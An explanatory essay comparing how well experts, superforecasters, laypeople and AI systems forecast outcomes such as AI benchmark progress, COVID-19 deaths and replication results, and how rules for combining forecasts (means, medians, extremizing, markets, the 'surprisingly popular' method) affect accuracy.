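| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
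| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some measures have two starting values because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was still open.

This was not a victory for a lay crowd. AI Digest recruited mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters of the respondents said they had professional or academic experience in AI, although most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

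The enthusiasts did better on FrontierMath than LEAP's experts, who answered about six months later and so had much less of the year left to predict. The enthusiasts' median was 40 per cent and the experts' was 31. Some of that was luck. People who answered before the o3 announcement were about 30 per cent too low and people who answered after it were about 10 per cent too high, so their errors partly cancelled out in the overall median. The enthusiasts also saw a higher starting figure, OpenAI's own score of about 24 per cent for o3, while LEAP showed its panel the 19 per cent from Epoch AI's stricter testing.

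The enthusiasts were much worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. Their revenue forecast was about half the true figure, and their forecast of the share of Americans who would call technology the country's biggest problem was more than three times the true share. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models to "high", which it did. About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87 per cent of these ranges for SWE-Bench Verified, but only 58 per cent for revenue.

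Forecasters' general views on AI didn't help much. People who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the benchmark results slightly better than people who expected them sooner, but the difference could be chance.

### Who expects the fastest progress?

Across these studies, the public usually expects the slowest AI progress and the leaders of AI companies expect the fastest. Superforecasters and experts fall between them, with experts usually expecting slightly faster progress than superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 LEAP forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71 per cent of them and more in 21 per cent. Superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from experts in 69 per cent and expected less progress in most of the others.

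Expert and public forecasts overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen expert would forecast faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time. The four kinds of expert (computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists) hardly differed from each other.

There are plenty of exceptions to the order:

- Superforecasters expected driverless cars to provide 8 per cent of US ride-hailing trips in 2030. The public said 12 per cent and experts 20.
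- Superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45 per cent of the sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, against 25 per cent for experts and 15 for the public. For 2027, the public expected a larger share than experts did.
- The public gave the earliest date, 2031, for three companies with five or fewer employees each to be worth $10 billion. Experts said 2032 and superforecasters 2033.
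- The public gave a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030 a slightly higher chance than experts did, 26 per cent against 23, although what that question measures is open to dispute.

None of these questions has resolved, so the public may yet prove more accurate on some of them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster thought he was giving more weight than the experts to regulation and physical obstacles in his forecast on driverless cars. He compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly.

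The accuracy of company leaders is the hardest to judge. Todd concludes that they were slightly too optimistic, and that reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. He also finds that *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, was among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90 per cent of its speed. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

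I think Todd is right about the direction, but his essay is not a scored test. He chose which statements to compare, and most of what company leaders say is too vague to score. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, and it is hard to settle whether it did. Company leaders also have a financial interest in optimism. Someone who always predicts fast progress will look like a good forecaster whenever progress is fast, and the LEAP panellists who distrusted these predictions reasonably cited Musk's record on self-driving cars.

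Todd's ranking differs from the usual order only in putting superforecasters alongside the public as the groups that underestimated AI most. The tournament supports this placement, since superforecasters gave the AI results less than half the probability that experts did. LEAP mostly doesn't support it, since superforecasters there were close to experts on FrontierMath and slightly ahead of them on METR's tasks.

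### Why were most of the forecasts too low?

Epoch AI suggests that the AI Digest respondents predicted benchmarks better than real-world effects partly because they had more benchmark data to extrapolate. That fits the pattern, but it can't fully explain the revenue forecasts, because respondents had a revenue trend to extrapolate and growth then sped up. The survey gave a starting figure that was a few months old, and many respondents multiplied it by two or three. Even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8 times in the year.

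People may also avoid extreme answers, but a general habit of doing so would make forecasts of every technology too low, and some were too high. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected the capture of carbon dioxide from the air to reach 32 to 60 times its actual level, and the AI Digest respondents overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified.

A more popular explanation is that people expect linear growth from things that grow exponentially. Todd says he made a version of this mistake. Early in a benchmark's growth, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, because both are doublings, but he had treated it more like going from 10 to 12.

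LEAP's numbers make me doubt that this was the main problem. The best FrontierMath score rose from about zero to 19 per cent in roughly the year before the panel answered. Extending that trend in a straight line would have given a forecast of about 67 per cent for the end of 2027. The experts forecast 55 per cent and the public 38, so both groups must have expected progress to slow. Some of them said so in their written reasons. A common view among the low forecasters was that the fastest gains were over and scores were about to level off.

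The forecasts for METR's tasks look similar. One panellist interpreted METR's results as growth of four to ten times a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. Starting from 1.5 hours in April 2026, even fourfold annual growth would give about 4 hours by the end of December. All three median forecasts were lower, at 3 to 3.5 hours.

My best guess is that forecasters knew roughly what the trend was but expected it to change. They expected a slowdown in AI and a take-off in climate technology, and neither happened. This would also help explain why nobody in the tournament could beat a rule that just extended the trend. Todd describes the same thing in his early forecasts. Progress had sped up after 2024, but he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one.

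The choice of questions makes the forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. A forecast for 2030 can be proved too low as early as 2026, if AI has already passed it, but can't be proved too high until 2030. Early checks of long-range forecasts will therefore show mostly underestimates, even if the forecasts are fine on average. This applies to the experts' forecasts of 75 per cent on FrontierMath and 33 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro.

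Questions with a fixed date that has passed are the fairest test of forecasts. LEAP's experts underestimated the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 by 10 points, and the public underestimated it by 14. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work by then, but the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. These underestimates are much smaller than the ones that get quoted.

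AI companies also concentrate their efforts on benchmarks, so a list made up mostly of benchmarks will favour people who expect rapid progress. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

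## Where else have lay people matched or trailed specialists?

Experts forecast AI progress slightly better than the public, but both groups underestimated it and neither clearly beat a trend line. In other fields, the gap between the groups depends heavily on the question. Experts' estimates of how deadly COVID-19 was were several times closer to the truth than the public's, but their forecasts of how many people it would kill were only a little closer. In one experiment on motivation, a crowd of online workers ranked the results more accurately than a crowd of professors.

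### Forecasting the COVID-19 toll

In April 2020, a few weeks into Britain's first lockdown, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 UK experts and 2,086 UK laypeople to forecast four figures for the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). They recruited the experts through social media. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists. Some laypeople struggled with the instructions, so the researchers also reported results for the 524 who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. The table gives each group's median.

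| End of 2020 | Experts | Most numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | About 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |

Experts and the public both forecast far too few deaths, and the experts' median was only 10,000 closer. On infections, the experts' median was too low by a factor of 1.6 and the public's by a factor of 25. The actual infection totals and fatality rates are estimates, since nobody could count every infection, but no plausible correction would make the public's median forecast of 250,000 infections accurate.

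Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may have done well on the fatality rates simply because they had seen the early estimates. Laypeople's answers fit that explanation. Their median answers of 20,000 deaths and 250,000 infections imply 80 deaths per 1,000 infections, twice the rate the median layperson gave. The experts' figures imply 7.5 per 1,000, close to their answer of 9.5. Medians from separate questions needn't agree exactly, but a twofold gap suggests that many laypeople had no clear idea of how infections related to deaths. They may have been thinking of confirmed cases, which were in the news every day and left out most infections.

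Both groups were overconfident. The researchers asked both groups for a range with a 75 per cent chance of containing the true figure. The experts' ranges contained it 36 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the question, and the public's 8 to 20 per cent.

To compare the groups as crowds, Recchia and colleagues merged each group's ranges into a single probability forecast and scored it. The experts beat even the most numerate laypeople on all four questions. The experts' error was 10 per cent lower on infections and 22 per cent lower on deaths. On the two fatality rates, the laypeople's error was about four and six times as large as the experts'.

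Specialists with closer expertise also forecast too low. In mid-March 2020, 18 specialists in modelling infectious disease forecast how many cases the United States would have reported by 29 March. The count was 139,061, above the highest figure that 15 of them had thought likely. Published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic had often been too high, and four of seven "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred. Epidemiologists therefore have no consistent bias that someone could correct for in their next forecast.

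Modellers and forecasting enthusiasts on Metaculus had mixed results against each other. In early May 2020, the modellers' median forecast for US COVID-19 deaths that year was 256,000, and the Metaculus median was 197,000. The modellers were closer to the official count, which reached 379,705. But Recchia and colleagues cite work in which Metaculus forecasters beat modellers on several other COVID-19 questions.

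### Predicting how people behave

Laypeople ought to do better on questions about ordinary human behaviour, which they have watched all their lives. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, described 27 prominent findings to 233 people without a PhD in psychology and asked them whether each would replicate, meaning that a new study would get the same result. Other laboratories had already repeated all 27 studies, and 14 had replicated.

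The 123 participants who saw only a description were right 59 per cent of the time. The other 110, who also saw a measure of how strong the original evidence was, were right 67 per cent of the time. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 52 per cent. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn't Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, participants leaned towards optimism but could still tell the sounder findings from the weaker ones.

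Researchers betting in prediction markets correctly predicted the replication results of 73 per cent of 103 published findings. The findings came from four replication projects, including the two that Hoogeveen and colleagues used. Part of the gap between this figure and lay people's 59 per cent probably comes from averaging, because a market price combines many people's judgements, while the 59 per cent is the accuracy of an average individual.

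*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) is a fairer test, though it compares beginners with experienced assessors of research rather than the public with specialists. Working in small groups, 88 beginners and 98 more experienced people judged claims from papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Replication teams then tested 29 of the claims. The beginners classified 69 per cent correctly and the experienced participants 61 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so neither group clearly beat the 66 per cent that someone would have scored by always predicting success.

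Experts can do much worse than this. The same paper describes a study in which cancer researchers, with an average of almost 90 publications each, predicted the results of repeating five experiments on mice. None of the five replicated, and the researchers correctly predicted statistical significance only 30 per cent of the time. They shared a bias towards believing work in their own field.

### Professors against online workers

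DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, compared academics and non-specialists on the same questions. They paid 9,861 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. They randomly gave each worker one of 18 versions of the instructions, which offered motives such as cash, a donation to charity, a lottery or a comparison with other people.

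The forecasters saw the average score for three versions of the experiment and predicted it for the other 15. For example, they saw that workers who got no bonus for their score averaged 1,521 points and workers who got 10 cents for every 100 points averaged 2,175. The academics were mostly behavioural economists and psychologists, and the online forecasters were Mechanical Turk workers who had not been in the experiment.

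| Forecasters | Average individual's error, in points | Error of the group's average | Rank correlation of the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 academics | 169 | 93 | 0.83 |
| 147 PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.86 |
| 158 undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.87 |
| 160 MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.71 |
| 762 online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.95 |

The rank correlation measures how well a group put the 15 versions in order. It is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

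The undergraduates' average forecast was slightly closer than the academics', although the typical undergraduate was further off. The five-point lead is too small to mean much, and the online workers are a better test because students at Chicago and Berkeley don't represent the public. The online workers' average forecast missed by 50% more than the academics' did, but it ranked the 15 versions almost perfectly.

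Both results have the same cause. Many online workers predicted scores that were too low, and a quarter of them underestimated the overall average by at least 200 points. DellaVigna and Pope think the survey may have encouraged this, because the sliders started at the left. A bias that lowers every forecast by a similar amount makes the predicted scores inaccurate without changing their order. The workers' lead in ranking did not come from the size of their group, since random samples of 208 of them averaged a rank correlation of 0.94.

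The academics made a different kind of shared error. Their worst forecast was for a payment of one cent per 1,000 points, where they expected workers to average 1,657 points and the workers averaged 1,883. Economists know the argument that a very small payment can motivate people less than none, and it may have lowered the forecasts. DellaVigna and Pope allow that a group-wide error on one version could come from a common misreading of the literature.

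Among the academics, full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and researchers who had published on the motive in question did no better than others. DellaVigna and Pope found accurate forecasters among the online workers by using each person's error on one easy forecast, with a few other measures, to select the most promising fifth. Groups of 20 of these workers missed by 81 points on average, compared with 101 for groups of 20 academics.

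### Free rides to the pharmacy

Lay people and specialists both did badly at predicting the results of a much larger experiment, also about human behaviour. In *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not*, Milkman, Ellis and colleagues (2024) tested eight sets of text messages on 3.66 million customers of CVS, an American pharmacy chain. All eight encouraged people to get a COVID-19 booster, and one also offered a free return trip by taxi app. Among customers who got no messages, 5.09 per cent had a booster within 30 days.

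The researchers then showed the messages to 199 laypeople and 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs, told them the rate without messages and asked them to forecast the rate with each one. The table gives the forecast increases in percentage points.

| | Laypeople | Behavioural scientists | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders alone | 12.2 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Reminder with a free ride | 20.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 |

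The scientists were much closer, but a forecast that the messages would do nothing would have beaten both groups. The scientists may have generalized from earlier reminders, which had raised vaccination by up to 4 points, but in settings where more people were getting vaccinated anyway.

The public and the scientists also both picked the free ride as the best of the eight options, but it added no benefit over an ordinary reminder. The White House had backed a similar scheme in 2021, so a poll of the public, scientists and policymakers would have shown all three agreeing on the wrong answer.

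Milkman and colleagues report a correlation of −0.01 between the laypeople's forecasts and the actual effects of the eight messages, and 0.24 for the scientists. These correlations deserve little weight because the best and worst messages differed by only about a quarter of a percentage point, so the forecasters were trying to rank near ties. In the key-pressing experiment, the differences were large enough to rank, with average scores on the versions being forecast ranging from 1,602 to 2,188.

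### Experts against a trend line

Simple models can also forecast better than specialists. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, took the ranges that energy specialists had given in earlier surveys for future costs and compared them with forecasts from models that extended past costs according to time or the amount produced. They checked both against 2019 costs for six technologies. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their central forecasts were closer.

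Both methods expected too little progress in almost every technology. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament expected too much progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, and they didn't beat a trend rule either. None of this shows that the public forecasts better than specialists, because Meng and colleagues had no lay group. Few people know what a solar panel cost last year, so a poll of the public would probably have done worse than the specialists.

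*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarises three studies that compared human forecasts of disease with those of mathematical models. People generally predicted cases better than the models did, but in the two studies of COVID-19, the models' combined forecast was better on deaths. This may be because deaths follow infections by several weeks, so a model can predict them from recent data.

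### What the 30 per cent claim compared

The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 per cent seems to be the strongest case against specialists, because the analysts had secret information as well as training. The winning team's best method beat the analysts' prediction market by 34.7 per cent on Brier scores, which measure forecast error, but this doesn't mean that anybody was right 30 per cent more often. If the market had scored 0.20, the method would have scored about 0.13.

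The newspaper column that made the claim famous can't have relied on that result, because fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know what figures the columnist had seen. People retelling the claim may have confused two similar margins. AI Impacts, in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes an account in which the whole project beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30 per cent. In the same account, superforecasters beat the project's own market of volunteers by about as much.

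A year after the comparison with the analysts, superforecasters got a market of their own. It was about as accurate as the method that had won that comparison was on the same questions. Superforecasters alone would therefore probably have beaten the analysts' market by a good margin, but this inference combines results from two different years, and nobody tested it directly.

The analysts' market was also a poor measure of what analysts know. Mandel re-examined a study in which five analysts, working alone, answered the same questions as the market. Their average Brier score was 0.194 and the market's was 0.188, so trading barely improved accuracy. In the key-pressing experiment, by contrast, averaging cut the academics' error by nearly half. A market on a classified network can have few traders, in which case the price may not move far towards what the best-informed people believe.

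A fair comparison would combine both groups' forecasts in the same way. Technicalities and colleagues found only one study that did this. It was unpublished, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3 per cent.

### Which questions suit a lay crowd

Familiarity with human behaviour helps laypeople predict which of several options will work better, if the options differ noticeably, but not how big the effect will be. The online workers and the vaccination forecasters both got the size badly wrong, in opposite directions. A pollster could ask a lay crowd to rank the options and take the effect sizes from past data.

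Much of the public's deficit on COVID-19 came from missing data. Supplying data can help, as the evidence ratings did for Hoogeveen's participants, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. The vaccination forecasters knew the starting rate and still expected it to more than triple. Members of the public who forecast AI progress saw the same background figures as the experts but were further off than them on the hardest mathematics test.

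A lay crowd could in principle beat experts who share a bias, but actual cases are hard to find. Nobody asked the public the questions on which the cancer researchers and energy specialists were badly biased. Where researchers did ask both groups, the public usually made the same mistake as the experts, and often a larger one. Both groups underestimated COVID-19 deaths and AI progress, and overestimated how well free rides would work.

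Quick feedback mostly helps specialists. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, are known for giving accurate probabilities, but professionals in other fields seldom get such regular correction. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies in which experienced professionals were asked about their own fields and gave ranges meant to contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. In every study, the ranges contained it less often than that on average. The professors in DellaVigna and Pope's study had rarely had their predictions about experiments recorded, let alone scored, which may be why seniority gave them no advantage.

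Answering a single question about technology can require more than one of these sources. For example, the number of homes that will have a robot in ten years depends partly on whether people will tolerate a machine in the kitchen, and a lay crowd can probably say which chores they would hand over first. It also depends on the robot's price, and extrapolating the trend in motor and battery prices is likely to predict that better than the public can, and perhaps better than the engineers can.

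## How should many forecasts be combined into one?

In the 2013–14 season of the IARPA tournament, the same volunteers lost to the intelligence analysts, tied with them or beat them, depending on how the researchers combined their answers. Aggregation, or combining many answers into one, can therefore matter as much as who answers. The best AI forecasting systems now combine many forecasts too, and on some tests they have matched superforecasters.

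### Five rules for the same seven forecasts

Suppose seven people forecast the chance that a city will license driverless buses by the end of next year, and their answers are 2, 55, 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90 per cent. Two of the rules below use odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 75 per cent chance means odds of 3.

| Rule | How it works | Combined forecast | Brier score if the city licenses the buses | Brier score if it doesn't |
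|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the forecasts and divide by seven | 62% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Median | Take the middle forecast | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Trimmed mean | Drop the highest and lowest, then average the other five | 68% | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Geometric mean of odds | Multiply the seven odds and take the seventh root | 58% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Extremized mean | Square the odds of the mean | 72% | 0.08 | 0.52 |

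One outcome can't show which rule is best. The case for each rule depends on why the seven people disagree, and especially on what the person who said 2 per cent knows.

The diversity prediction theorem supports using the mean. If the city licenses the buses, the seven people's Brier scores average 0.22, while their mean forecast scores 0.15. But a single answer can move the mean a lot. Without the forecast of 2 per cent, the mean would have been 72 per cent instead of 62.

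The median is a better choice than the mean when a forecaster gives an extreme answer after misreading the question, because one such answer barely moves it. But if the forecaster has inside knowledge, such as a council member who knows that a plan has been abandoned, the median largely discards the most useful answer in the group. Careless answers are common in public polls and inside knowledge is rare, which favours the median. The public's median did beat its mean on the ForecastBench questions. A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops the most extreme answers and averages the rest.

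The geometric mean of odds, by contrast, gives extreme answers a lot of weight. If the 2 per cent had been 0.1 per cent, the mean would have fallen by less than a point, but the geometric mean of odds would have fallen from 58 to 47 per cent. One answer of exactly 0 would drag it to 0. The argument for using it is that new evidence multiplies the odds. Suppose the council publishes a safety report that doubles everyone's odds. Averaging the seven updated forecasts gives 72 per cent, while doubling the odds of the old mean gives 76. The geometric mean of odds gives 73 per cent either way. That consistency is attractive for a group of practised forecasters who can tell 2 per cent from 0.1, but it is of little use in a survey where many people type 0 or 100.

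### Why push an average away from 50 per cent?

Extremizing usually means raising the odds of a combined forecast to some power above 1. It is done mainly because people hold different pieces of the evidence. Suppose five people start at even odds, and each has seen a different, independent clue that doubles the odds. Each person says 67 per cent, and so does any average of the five. Someone who had seen all five clues would have doubled the odds five times, to 32 to 1, and said 97 per cent. Raising the group's odds to the fifth power gives the same answer. If all five had read the same newspaper story, there would be only one clue, and 67 per cent would be right.

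In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2014) give another reason to make a combined forecast more extreme, which applies to the mean but not the median. Someone whose considered view is 95 per cent has far more room to err downwards than upwards, so random error pulls the mean towards 50 per cent.

Researchers can't observe how much independent information a crowd holds, so they choose the extremizing power that would have worked best on past questions. This is risky when new questions differ from the old ones, because the crowd may share a bias on the new ones, and extremizing would make it more confident in its mistake. In 2022, for example, experts gave a 25 per cent chance to the score that AI eventually reached on the MMLU exam questions. Squaring their odds would have cut this to 10 per cent and worsened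 their Brier score from 0.56 to 0.81.

### Weighting and selecting people

All five rules treat people equally, although some forecast better than others. Suppose two people estimate a quantity with independent errors, typically 10 for one and 20 for the other. A plain average has a typical error of 11.2, which is worse than using the better person alone. Weights of four to one, in inverse proportion to the squared errors, reduce it to 8.9. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the less accurate person is zero.

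These calculations assume that the analyst knows how good each person is. Usually the analyst has only a handful of resolved questions to go on, and a lucky guesser can get the best score on so few. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, proposed a rule that needs less information. It ranks people by some sign of ability, such as a few recent scores, and takes a plain average of the top five. This was accurate across a wide range of conditions in 90 existing data sets. Selection also worked in predicting the key-pressing experiment, where 20 selected online workers beat groups of 20 academics.

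The Good Judgment Project, the university team that won the IARPA tournament, ran large-scale tests of forecaster selection, training and teamwork. It assigned volunteers at random to different conditions, so its comparisons are stronger than most in this field.

- **Training.** Welton Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that a tutorial of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent over untrained volunteers.
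- **Teams.** Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner (2015), in *Superforecasting*, report that after the first year people working in online teams were 23 per cent more accurate than people working alone.
- **Selection.** Each year the project moved its top 2 per cent into teams of their own. Tetlock and Gardner put the share who kept that rank the next year at about 70 per cent. If the ranking had been pure luck, the share would have been about 2 per cent.

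The team result measures how accurate the members were, not how much combining their forecasts improved accuracy. Teammates who share information give answers that are better and also more alike, so averaging or extremizing those answers helps less.

### Markets against polls

A prediction market weights forecasts automatically, because people who are more confident can stake more, and those who do well have more to stake later. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested whether markets beat prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and are scored on their accuracy. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people in the Good Judgment Project to markets or polls and compared their forecasts of 261 events over two seasons.

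The market price was more accurate than the plain mean of the poll. But the polled teams' combined forecast beat the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result, which in practice meant moving it closer to 0% or 100%. The poll's lead was largest at the start of long-running questions.

A newspaper that compares a market price with a raw poll average is comparing a weighted crowd with an unweighted one. A one-off survey can't use the winning method, though, because its respondents have no track records and each give only one forecast.

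### When the majority is wrong

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) presents a rule for combining answers without knowing anyone's track record. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people think so, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes, and on average they expect 90 per cent of people to agree. The other 35 know about Harrisburg and also know that most people don't, so they expect 80 per cent to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 80 = 86.5 per cent, which leaves 13.5 per cent for "no". Since "no" actually got 35 per cent, well above its prediction,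 the rule picks "no".

The "surprisingly popular" method chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If it were, perhaps 95 per cent would say yes, but because it isn't, 65 per cent do. People who understand this but are unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital will predict a yes vote between 65 and 95 per cent, so the average prediction must be higher than 65. In theory, the correct answer therefore always gets more votes than people predict. Prelec and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of question, including state capitals, general knowledge and skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and found about a fifth fewer errors than under majority voting.

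The rule of choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted fails if nobody knows the answer, because the votes then look the same whichever answer is true. It also fails if people misjudge each other. Suppose 90 of 100 people say that astronauts landed on the Moon and expect 95 per cent to agree, while the ten who think the landings were faked know that they are outnumbered and expect 85 per cent to say yes. The average prediction is 94 per cent, but only 90 per cent say yes, so the rule gives the wrong answer, that the landings were faked. Both weaknesses matter for questions about technology. The rule might help with a fact that a minority already knows, such as whether a company has begun testing a product, but there may be no informed minority on how many home robots there will be in ten years.

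### How AI forecasters overtook the public

The same rules for combining forecasts apply when some of the forecasters are machines. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) took the median forecast of 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this median and the median forecast from a tournament with 925 human participants, but 31 questions are enough to detect only a large difference.

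*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests AI models on questions about things that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest are generated from databases on subjects such as conflicts and share prices. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and a sample of the public answered 200 of the questions. The best models were then only about as accurate as the public's median forecast, and clearly less accurate than the superforecasters' median.

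The public's median ranked second at that time. By October 2025 it was 22nd, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* It fell because its 2024 answers stayed in the ranking while new models passed them. The superforecasters were still first, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was the first to rank above them on the market questions. It works like a small crowd. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning before it produces a final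 forecast.

### Objections to the parity finding

The sharpest critic is Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts were collected once, in 2024, from people who worked largely alone and had little chance to update them. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight superforecasters answered each question, while even the company's smallest commissions use 16 or more. ForecastBench also has only yes-or-no questions, and AI developers now know the sources of the half that is drawn from databases.

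The two sides answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, though it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post objected that it put a single model at a disadvantage by comparing it with a crowd's median. Systems like Cassi's have since removed much of that disadvantage.

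The most serious objection is that entrants can copy the market price, which ForecastBench shows them on its market questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it submitted the exact price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the prices they had been given and found that 442 did significantly worse than they would have by submitting those prices unchanged.

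No entry beat the price after Dominus corrected for having run 527 tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median did, but luck alone would have produced about two such results. However, critics and supporters had singled out those two entries before Dominus ran the tests, so luck is a less convincing explanation than it would be if they had been picked out afterward.

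A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster should often end up near an accurate price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some used them in their written reasoning. When forecasters copy the price, a high score on market questions is weaker evidence of independent judgement, for people as well as machines. The superforecasters' score on this half of the test is also based on only 57 resolved questions.

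Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. Ten of its Pros, professional forecasters with strong records, answer some of the same questions as the bots in the same season, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. It scores the Pros' combined forecast against that of the ten best bots, which it picks using other questions so that bots don't make the team just because they were lucky on the shared ones. A negative score means that the Pros won. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported a summer score of −0.26, far too small a gap to show that the Pros were better.

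Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead in these contests as evidence in favor of human forecasters. That was fair until mid-2025 but is now out of date. Individual Pros still do well. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. As a team, the bots nearly tied the Pros, which suggests that combining forecasts helps bots more than it helps Pros.

Adding more forecasters helps only up to a point. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. This is the strongest recent evidence for choosing a small accurate group over a large mixed one. The reason is the same one that lowered the weaker person's weight above, which is that a poor forecaster who makes the same mistakes as a good one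 adds only error.

### What people still add

Much of the accuracy of AI forecasts comes from people, through market prices. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the market price. Dominus converted their market results to a scale on which always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. These models can't search for news, so the leading systems probably depend less on prices. Still, a price exists only if people trade, so an AI system that relies on prices can't replace the people who set them.

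Prices set by people are also imperfect. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in one direction in some of the most consequential areas.

Adding human forecasts to a machine's can also improve accuracy if the two make different errors. Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own, which made them 17 to 28 per cent more accurate. Averaging the human and machine forecasts did better still. Those models are three years old, so the gain may no longer be as large. Whether a lay crowd should get any weight alongside a 2026 system depends on how much their errors overlap, which a pollster can learn only from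 resolved questions that both have answered.

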